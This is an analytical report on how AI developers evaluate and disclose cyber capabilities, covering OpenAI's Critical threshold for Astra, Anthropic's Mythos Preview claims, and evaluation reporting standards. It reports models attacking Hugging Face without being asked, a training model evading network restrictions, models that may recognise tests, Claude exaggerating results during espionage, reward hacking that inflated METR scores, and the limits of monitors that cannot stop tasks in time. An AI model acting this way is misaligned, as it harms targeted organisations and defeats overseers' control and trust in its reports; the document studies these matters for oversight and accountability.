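Nolan asked several safety specialists whether the July models had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion, since the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

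Johnston also noted how OpenAI might disagree. The phrase "of all severity levels" could mean that a model has to demonstrate the most serious kinds of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's kernel. It was unclear whether the July exploits went that far. OpenAI could also argue that a few successful exploits fall far short of the danger the framework describes, which is exploits "for all software".

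But the phrase about severity appears only in the zero-day route, not in the route for novel attacks, which the incident fits rather well. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than a high-level goal would give. OpenAI's framework also lists operations "involving novel zero-days" as an example of novel attacks. To keep the models below Critical on this route, OpenAI would probably have to argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target.

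Axios reported that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test and believes they would have prevented the break-in. That matters for the risk to the public from the released version of Sol, but not for the rating, which depends on what a model can do without safeguards.

The better argument for a High rating is that one incident is little evidence of how many other companies the model could break into. Still, Hugging Face was a real company with real defences, which cyber ranges try to imitate, so the incident deserves more weight than another good benchmark score.

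OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report. Its closest answer came on 7 August, when it wrote that it had assessed previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", at High. It did not name the more capable, unreleased model or give reasons. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implied that the unreleased model had not received that rating. Neither statement makes clear whether OpenAI had formally rated the unreleased model.

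OpenAI may not have thought a rating was urgent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed to the company underestimating what the model could do. This is a serious problem for any system of thresholds. The framework lets OpenAI choose when to test a model during development, so an unreleased model can acquire a dangerous skill before anyone checks for it.

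### Twenty-five days without a rating

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of test results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

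In February, the same uncertainty had been enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. In August, it led OpenAI to give Astra an intermediate status, with much stricter controls but no Critical rating. The framework partly allows for this. It requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to add protections during development when it forecasts that a model will become Critical. However, the duty to halt development applies only when a model crosses the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not place Astra above that threshold until 1 September, 25 days later.

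Treating the two levels differently is defensible, since halting development is far more disruptive than restricting some customers. But OpenAI could have written into its framework in advance that "cannot rule out" had different consequences at each level. Outsiders learned this only when it happened.

### What Astra did in the tests

OpenAI cited a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the fix, and has to build an exploit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the benchmark awards up to 16 marks for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands, which earns all 16.

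The score combines five attempts at each flaw, so it doesn't measure reliability. If Astra had a 60% chance of success on each attempt, it would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score. Its actual success rate was probably higher, because it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But the benchmark is saturated at 100%, and it didn't test the discovery of new flaws.

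OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Attackers often use old flaws against systems that nobody has updated, so this is a real skill, but it is weak evidence that a model can produce zero-day exploits.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training cutoff. OpenAI says that Astra ran arbitrary code at "much higher" rates than Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit. These discoveries are more informative than the score because no training data could have contained the answers.

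Other tests gave similar results. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program operates without its source code, using 19 privately written programs to avoid contamination. Given four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which has 22 software components inspired by those in the company's internal systems, Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one. OpenAI says it doesn't depend on these components alone to contain its models.

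The most important evidence came from longer exercises against a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours, it had a working attack that escaped the browser's internal confinement. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

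That result would satisfy even the demanding reading of "all severity levels" that Johnston had suggested in July. It might also explain why Astra got a different rating from Sol, though OpenAI has not said so. OpenAI's accounts of the exercise differ slightly. In its 1 September post, the company wrote that Astra had combined multiple vulnerabilities to take control, while the system card describes an attack that used one.

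Irregular's results fit the definition less clearly. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI's experts allowed web access, so the difference in results may be due to elicitation. Irregular may also mean something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI does by "hardened".

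Astra clearly found zero-days and turned them into exploits with almost no help. The Critical definition also requires that a model can do this in "many" systems, which is harder to establish from a browser, an operating system and Irregular's assorted targets. When OpenAI announced the designation, it quoted the full definition but described its finding in softer terms, as an ability to exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". That description leaves out the words "critical systems" and "all severity levels".

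OpenAI seems to have interpreted the ambiguous words in the definition cautiously, which is sensible for a model this capable. The July models might have received the same rating if OpenAI had interpreted the definition this way then. Sol did much worse than Astra in the published tests, so its High rating is at least plausible. The system card uses Sol for its comparisons and does not give separate results for the unreleased July model.

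Models rated at different levels can have close scores on the same test. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's later figures for ExploitGym, where Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model rated High, scored 32.1%. OpenAI did not base either rating on this test alone, but a ten-point gap does not show that only Astra poses a new kind of threat.

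### What an outsider can check

| Evidence | Who could check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on ExploitBench | Researchers with vetted access to Astra | The ordinary version refuses most exploit work |
| Results on the 20 newer flaws | Researchers with vetted access, using a similar set | OpenAI's written account does not list the flaws |
| Two zero-days | V8's maintainers, and the public once repairs appear | Details must stay secret until then |
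| Attacks on a browser and an operating system | The makers of those products | OpenAI withholds the names and configurations |
| Irregular's tests | Irregular | The results appear in OpenAI's own system card |

An ordinary customer can't reproduce the ExploitBench result. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit under its normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted defenders. OpenAI used Daybreak Blue for its published scores on the newer flaws, so those scores don't apply to the product most people use.

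OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the names of products that may still be vulnerable, but it could name them after the makers have released fixes. Outsiders could then judge how well protected the targets were. The makers can also give an independent opinion, as Mozilla did when it rated the Firefox flaws that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Cyber. No comparable statement accompanied Astra's designation.

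OpenAI's reasoning would be easier to check if the company had published a cutoff score for the cyber tests. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the system card gives thresholds for biology but none in its written account of the cyber tests. Readers can see that Astra did much better than Sol, but not what score would have kept Astra at High.

### The promise to halt

OpenAI acted more gradually in the summer than the framework's instruction to "halt further development" at Critical suggests. Much of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

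| Date | Assessment | Development |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Sol remains High | OpenAI stops research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then readmits work case by case. It pauses some reinforcement learning, including some for Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out for Astra | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter controls. Other Astra work continues |
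| 18 August | No change | Many Astra tasks remain paused, as does the largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 28 August | No change | OpenAI restarts a large run intended for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Astra designated Critical | Some smaller experimental runs remain on hold |
| 3 September | No change | OpenAI releases Astra, with its strongest cyber functions restricted |

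On a literal reading, OpenAI kept the promise. The halt lasts only until the company has specified its safeguards, which it had done by the time it designated Astra. The clause didn't strictly apply before then, so the August pauses went beyond what the framework required. The pauses also held up work. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

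If OpenAI had taken the same precautionary approach to Astra as it took to GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have had to halt all further development from 7 August until the new standard existed. Instead, some training and testing continued. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, and described the overall effect as a temporary slowdown in scaling.

OpenAI may have specified the standard soon after 7 August and continued only work that met it. The framework requires the standard to be "specified", not "published", so an internal document would be enough. But OpenAI has not said when it completed the standard, and outsiders would need that date to know whether Astra's development ever continued without one.

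The precautionary reading seems closer to what a reader of the framework would have expected. A company that fears a model may be Critical and doesn't have its safeguards ready is in the situation the clause describes. The literal reading also lets OpenAI decide when the duty begins, because it can finish the safeguards before announcing the rating. In this case, the large training run restarted four days before the designation that should have governed it.

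OpenAI had expected to make an update before any model reached Critical, and that update would probably have contained the standard now in dispute.

Incidents interrupted OpenAI's work more than the threshold did. OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in. Then, on 20 September, a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 about OpenAI's later disclosure, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Astra's designation at the start of September had not led to a comparable pause.

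### Release under restrictions

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI considered attacks by malicious users and harmful actions the model might take without being asked. Its scenarios included a self-spreading exploit, disruption of industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

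OpenAI's main restriction was on who could use Astra's cyber skills. A small group of testers got access for advanced work first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broad test of advanced cyber tasks. Everyone else got a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse more firmly. When tested with known tricks for getting around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

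To address the danger seen in July, OpenAI built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, placing tempting targets around each task to see whether a model would abandon its assignment to attack them. Without production safeguards, Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that passing such tests every time does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise a test.

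OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers let it use tools. The monitoring runs while the model works, so a harmful action can occur before the monitoring system intervenes. For some API requests, the system can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the task.

These safeguards are stricter than those for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the restrictions on exploit work appear to have a large effect. It is harder to judge whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as the framework requires, because OpenAI has not published how much residual risk it would accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made the same criticism of the safeguards for High models in 2025, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models.

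### The unfinished framework

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment, with some involvement from outside organisations. The Next Web reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework. It did not say who would write the new version.

A search in November 2026 found no version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework later than April 2025. OpenAI quoted the framework's cyber definitions unchanged when it designated Astra, so it has still not officially explained what "many", "hardened" and "of all severity levels" mean.

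OpenAI has instead described parts of its new approach in separate posts. In August, it set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from late September on training, containment and monitoring, which OpenAI said it was working to turn into a framework. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, according to IT之家, OpenAI had disconnected its frontier training environments from the live internet and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

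Together, these measures may amount to a Critical standard, and some are more specific than anything in the 2025 framework. But a company that has described its measures only as practices can change them without breaking a promise. A revised framework would show which measures OpenAI considers binding, and whether a model that might be Critical must meet them before development continues.

The revision also needs to cover models beyond Astra. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, and GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November, although it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym compared with Astra's 42.4%. If its successors are more capable still, they will also be rated Critical, and customers and governments will not be able to tell from the rating that the danger has grown.

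## Why is it hard to rely on a developer's own evaluation?

OpenAI placed Astra above its Critical threshold based mostly on tests it had designed, run and scored itself. In a vendor-reported evaluation like this, the developer controls the test and decides what to publish about it. Most of the public evidence on cyber thresholds comes from such evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe companies as "checking their own homework" and think outsiders are right to be sceptical, given that approach's record in other industries.

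A developer's own evaluation would be hard to rely on even if every developer were honest. The developer has to choose the tasks, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and each choice has several defensible answers. Suppose a team could reasonably test a capable model in five ways, each with a 20% chance of scoring it below the pass mark. If the results are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one test will do so. A team that expects a low score may stop when it gets one, sincerely believing that the test is finally working. A team that expects a high score will probably suspect the harness and keep fixing it. Either way, readers see one score and don't know about the others.

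The developer also chooses what to report. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Hiring outside testers doesn't fully solve this, because the developer can still influence when they test, what they test and what they publish.

### Incentives in both directions

A developer that rates its model's cyber capabilities as low avoids the cost of extra safeguards. But a high rating can be good publicity, and it can help the developer argue for laws that smaller or more open competitors would struggle to comply with.

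A developer may gain from either understating or overstating its models' abilities, so readers can't tell from a score alone which way to correct it. The developer's sales staff might want an impressive demonstration in the same month that its product team wants a rating low enough to release the model without delay. If developers only ever had a reason to understate, readers could add a margin to every published score. These incentives don't show what any particular company did.

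Suspicion of exaggeration has been strongest for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy had no cyber threshold, so the results of the model's cyber evaluations could not change the company's duties under that policy.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it had used its Mythos model to find "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" in a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Logan Graham, who heads the company's red team, said the model could find "tens of thousands", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

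*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the technical details. Over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so the team described only a few and acknowledged that this made some of its claims difficult to verify.

Its most striking comparison used Firefox flaws that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The team explained in a footnote that the target imitated part of Firefox but lacked the sandbox, which confines an attack, and the browser's other defences. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile reading of the system card, the 181 successes came from 250 runs, five in each of 50 categories. That is still a 72% success rate, but the 181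 are successful runs, not separate flaws.

Elsewhere in the same post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that all the exploits they discussed worked on fully hardened systems. They presumably meant the zero-day exploits in that part of the post. But a reader who missed the footnote could easily conclude that Mythos Preview had broken into a fully protected Firefox 181 times.

Anthropic had more support for its claim about severity. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic calculated that, if this rate held for the remaining reports, they would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. However, Anthropic sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

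The post also includes results that make the model look weaker. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had produced no working exploit that an attacker could use remotely, though it had written several that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. The team found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost under $50, but pointed out that the whole search cost nearly $20,000. A purely promotional account would probably have quoted only the smaller figure.

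Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to selected companies and open-source developers through its Project Glasswing programme. It argued that attackers might gain more than defenders in the short term, so defenders needed time to repair the most important software. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave another reason: no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

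### How much became public?

A week after the announcement, outsiders could check very little. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, searched the CVE catalogue of publicly known security flaws. It found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

Anthropic opened a public dashboard in May. Coopersmith (2026) copied its first totals to a security mailing list in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so a dated record exists outside the company's control. The November totals come from the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

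| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in open-source software | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The November row includes flaws that other Claude models found, so it does not measure Mythos Preview alone. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, compared with 6% in May. Only 1.7% of all the possible flaws had led to a patch.

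A low patch count doesn't show that the other findings were false. In May, Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the usual 90 days for repairs, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down. These reasons are plausible, but the first was weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, more than half of those flaws would still have been unpatched, unless Anthropic had since withdrawn many of them as duplicates.

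Review by security firms is a faster check than waiting for patches. By November, six firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as valid. But they had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones, so the rate may not apply to the rest. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without this check, 63% of all the reports it had sent.

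Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines "valid" generously, including flaws that somebody had already reported and those that maintainers do not intend to fix. The company itself calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact.

The findings of Glasswing's partners are even harder to check. Anthropic reported in May that about 50 of them had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Confidentiality agreements initially limited what they could share. According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, the partners had asked for these agreements, and Anthropic later loosened them so that findings could reach other defenders and the public.

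### What maintainers and researchers found

The best confirmation came from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but it had to judge each flaw worth fixing, and it knows the code better than any contractor does.

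The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, were much less impressed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called Anthropic's announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He never got direct access to the model, so somebody else used it to scan curl for him. Of the five vulnerabilities it reported, one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl.

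Curl still had flaws after the scan. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a community effort soon found 18 more, four of medium severity and the rest low. The later search probably involved more people and more time than the single scan, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that the scan missed a good deal.

Curl had a second test in November, when it joined a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities, rating 44 low and one medium. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers found that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report was completely wrong.

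Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem. But only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, far below the 94% that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed. Most of the disagreement was about whether the problem mattered to security. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. He also acknowledged that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

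The same disagreement appears across many projects. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings in Anthropic's public records. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers might underrate flaws in their own work, but Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy is generally to defer to them in disagreements about severity.

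By May, according to Anthropic's own figures, outside firms had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, with Anthropic assessing a small number itself. The reviewers confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, or 69% of the flaws that were valid. The April and May samples aren't strictly comparable, but the 89% agreement in April now looks like a poor basis for predicting thousands of severe vulnerabilities.

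Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings from its records, while maintainers had fixed only 202 of those listed. He argued that this cast doubt on the high rate of valid findings, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic counts a finding as withdrawn if it duplicates a known issue or if an edit to its details creates a new entry. His stronger criticism was that the totals didn't match, as the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, more than twice the 202 in the detailed records.

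In its November update, Anthropic lowered three of the project's totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings. To its credit, it announced the correction openly, but until then outsiders had been judging the project on counts that included the same bug more than once.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026) argued that nobody could tell whether the examples Anthropic had chosen were representative without knowing the rate of false alarms in Mythos Preview's unfiltered output. Some models that detect nearly every real bug also report convincing but imaginary flaws in correct code. Anthropic had a second copy of the model discard weak reports before any human saw them, so even a very high success rate among the reviewed findings wouldn't show how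 many false alarms the model had originally produced. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, an expert still has to sort through them, which makes the model much less useful to a beginner.

Schneier on Security was blunter by June, when Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing the details.

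Anthropic could accept much of this and still defend its decision to limit release. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic's April post had already described Opus 4.6 as good at finding flaws but nearly incapable of exploiting them unaided.

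The dashboard mostly tests whether the reported flaws are real, but the danger depends on whether the model can exploit them. A patch shows only that a flaw existed, so Anthropic could be right about all 37,966 of its findings and still be wrong about the danger. A model that overrates most of its findings could also be extremely dangerous if it can reliably exploit the few that matter.

There is less published evidence on exploits, but some of it comes from outside Anthropic. Mythos Preview had the best result on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic supported the benchmark's development, so it isn't completely independent of the company. The UK's AISI also tested Mythos Preview. The ExploitGym result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but GPT-5.5 was much closer to it than the comparison with Opus 4.6 might suggest. Axios had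 reported on launch day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a limited group of customers.

Anthropic's decision therefore looks reasonable as a precaution, even though the company overstated how severe the flaws were. Anthropic probably also gained the marketing benefit that Stenberg and Schneier pointed to, but that doesn't prove marketing was the motive, and the company gave up sales by keeping the model from most customers.

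### The espionage report

Anthropic had faced a similar complaint five months earlier. In November 2025, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work.

Security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. Other defenders could have used these to look for the same intruders in their own systems. Without them, outsiders could not independently confirm the campaign or its connection to China. They also couldn't tell whether "80–90%" referred to commands, hours or decisions, although the figure bears directly on thresholds for automated attacks.

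An incident report is harder to verify than a test, because nobody can rerun the incident and the developer holds the record of what its model did. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders could presumably confirm parts of its account. It also disclosed that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A company interested only in publicity might have left this out, because it made the attack look less impressive.

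Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the report by accusing people who wanted "regulatory capture" of scaring the public so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Nothing in the report could prove or disprove this accusation about motive. Meta had published open models of its own, so LeCun was not a neutral judge.

### What secrecy can justify, and what outsiders can check later

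Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and publishing the answers to a private test would contaminate it. The victims of an attack may not want anyone to know about it. But these reasons don't cover everything developers withhold. Anthropic could have published the false-alarm rate of Mythos Preview's raw output, or explained how it chose the 198 reports, without helping attackers.

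Most of the justified secrecy is also temporary. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic normally makes a flaw public 90 days after reporting it or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. Outsiders can then read the repaired code, see whether the flaw was serious and find out how long it had been there. For example, VulnCheck reviewed the early records and found several patches that predated Anthropic's reports. It also described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that another group, AISLE, had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it.

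However, the 90 days begin only when Anthropic sends the report. The company says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because of limited capacity, and outsiders may have to wait indefinitely to learn about them.

Anthropic has tried to reduce how much readers must rely on trust while they wait for a document by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it. It runs the document through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the fingerprint or write a different document with the same fingerprint. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the one published earlier.

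In April, Anthropic published 15 of these commitments, though it claimed to have found thousands of flaws. It also acknowledged their main limitation, which is that a fingerprint proves only that a file existed, and the file could be empty. A 17 July copy of the post still showed the fingerprints without the documents, but the earliest documents were not due until at least August.

Anthropic's public ledger, started in May, goes further. By November it had 7,349 entries, each with a fingerprint covering a finding's description, severity ratings and steps to reproduce it. Anthropic keeps the fingerprint even when it withdraws a finding. Otherwise, a company could commit to a thousand guesses, reveal the ten that turned out to be right and quietly delete the rest.

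Outsiders still need saved copies of the ledger to confirm its commitment dates, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a fingerprint first appeared in public. The ledger also includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can't tell from it how many of the 37,966 possible flaws were false alarms.

Developers could use the same technique for capability thresholds. OpenAI, for instance, could write its tests and pass marks in a document before testing a model, publish the document's fingerprint, and reveal the document after release. The document would need to include a long random string, because otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprint of every plausible pass mark and see which one matched. Outsiders could then confirm that OpenAI had not changed the pass mark after seeing the score, though they would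 still have to judge whether the mark made sense.

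## What must an evaluation report contain to support its claim?

Readers can't make much use of a pass mark fixed in advance unless they know which tasks the model attempted, with what tools and for how long. There is no agreed standard for what a cyber evaluation report must contain, but there are several partial ones, including industry advice, a reporting checklist for biology and chemistry, and a template for arguing that a model can't do serious harm.

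### Cumulative evidence

The Frontier Model Forum doubts that any single test can show whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so it recommends judging many kinds of evidence together. It lists five abilities that would be strong warning signs if a model were significantly better at them than existing tools: planning attacks, discovering a zero-day exploit, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and autonomously attacking a hardened target.

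The Forum admits it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough. Two developers could follow this advice and reach opposite conclusions about a model that showed three of the five abilities.

Adding tests also helps less than it seems to if they all share a weakness. Ten sets of hacking puzzles without defenders are no better than one set for learning how a model would cope with defenders. A report that relies on cumulative evidence should therefore explain what each test adds to the others.

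Developers don't collect the same evidence either. The Forum lists nine cyber benchmarks from its members' reports, though it says the list is not comprehensive. Seven of the nine appear under only one company. The other two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each appear under three companies, but SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary programming.

### Three kinds of claim

In more specific guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI asked outside evaluators to state whether a test is meant to support a claim about a capability, a comparison between models or the strength of a safeguard, because each kind of claim needs a different set-up.

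| Claim | Example in cyber | Set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can take over a simulated company network | The strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The harness, budget and cost, and why the test is a fair substitute for the real capability |
| Comparison | The new model is better at this than the old one | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The shared conditions, the tokens used and any known limitations |
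| Safeguard strength | The filters stop an expert attacker | The strongest credible attack by a specified kind of attacker, within a stated budget | The safeguards tested, and how hard the testers tried to get around them |

One score rarely supports all three claims. A harness built for a particular model may show the most that model can do, but it would be unfair to compare that score with another model's score from a plainer harness. A shared harness makes the comparison fairer but may understate what both models can do.

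The choice of harness can determine whether a capability appears at all. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a full set of tools around a very small language model. The system found all nine weaknesses planted in a program. Without the handcrafted tools, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, although it pointed to the right line of code for two.

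Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive capability belongs to the model, the tools and the test procedure together. That seems right, but the score of nine is still relevant to a threshold because attackers can build tools too. Its significance depends on how much expertise went into the tools. If an expert had to design them for each new target, the expert is still the bottleneck, but if the same tools work on any target, one expert could equip thousands of novices. A report should give results with and without specialised tools, and explain how much work is needed to adapt the tools to new targets.

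OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators apply its guidance, because many of them test its models. It asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. It also warns that safeguard tests with too large a budget can overstate a problem. This is true, but it also suits OpenAI, whose safeguards have failed such tests. But its advice on capability tests mostly raises scores. If a model is still improving when its budget runs out, OpenAI wants the evaluator to describe the score as a lower bound.

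OpenAI wrote the guidance for other people's reports and did not promise to follow it in its own system cards. The guidance allows evaluators to omit details for security or confidentiality. It also leaves open how to test what a model tends to do without being asked, the problem that the Hugging Face break-in exposed two months later.

### When a model games the test

OpenAI asks evaluators to check for several problems that can distort a score. Contamination and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to get credit without doing the intended task, make a model look more capable than it is. Refusals and broken tasks usually make it look less capable. For example, on a biology test in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused to answer or deliberately limited its answer 30% of the time, which OpenAI says explains its apparently lower score.

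The clearest numbers on reward hacking come from METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. According to OpenAI, METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only the first number would have thought the model could handle tasks about twice as long as the corrected estimate supports.

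METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it runs each task six times, uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and has several people review them. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Reviewers can detect cheating but not know how to handle it. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same harness.

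| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
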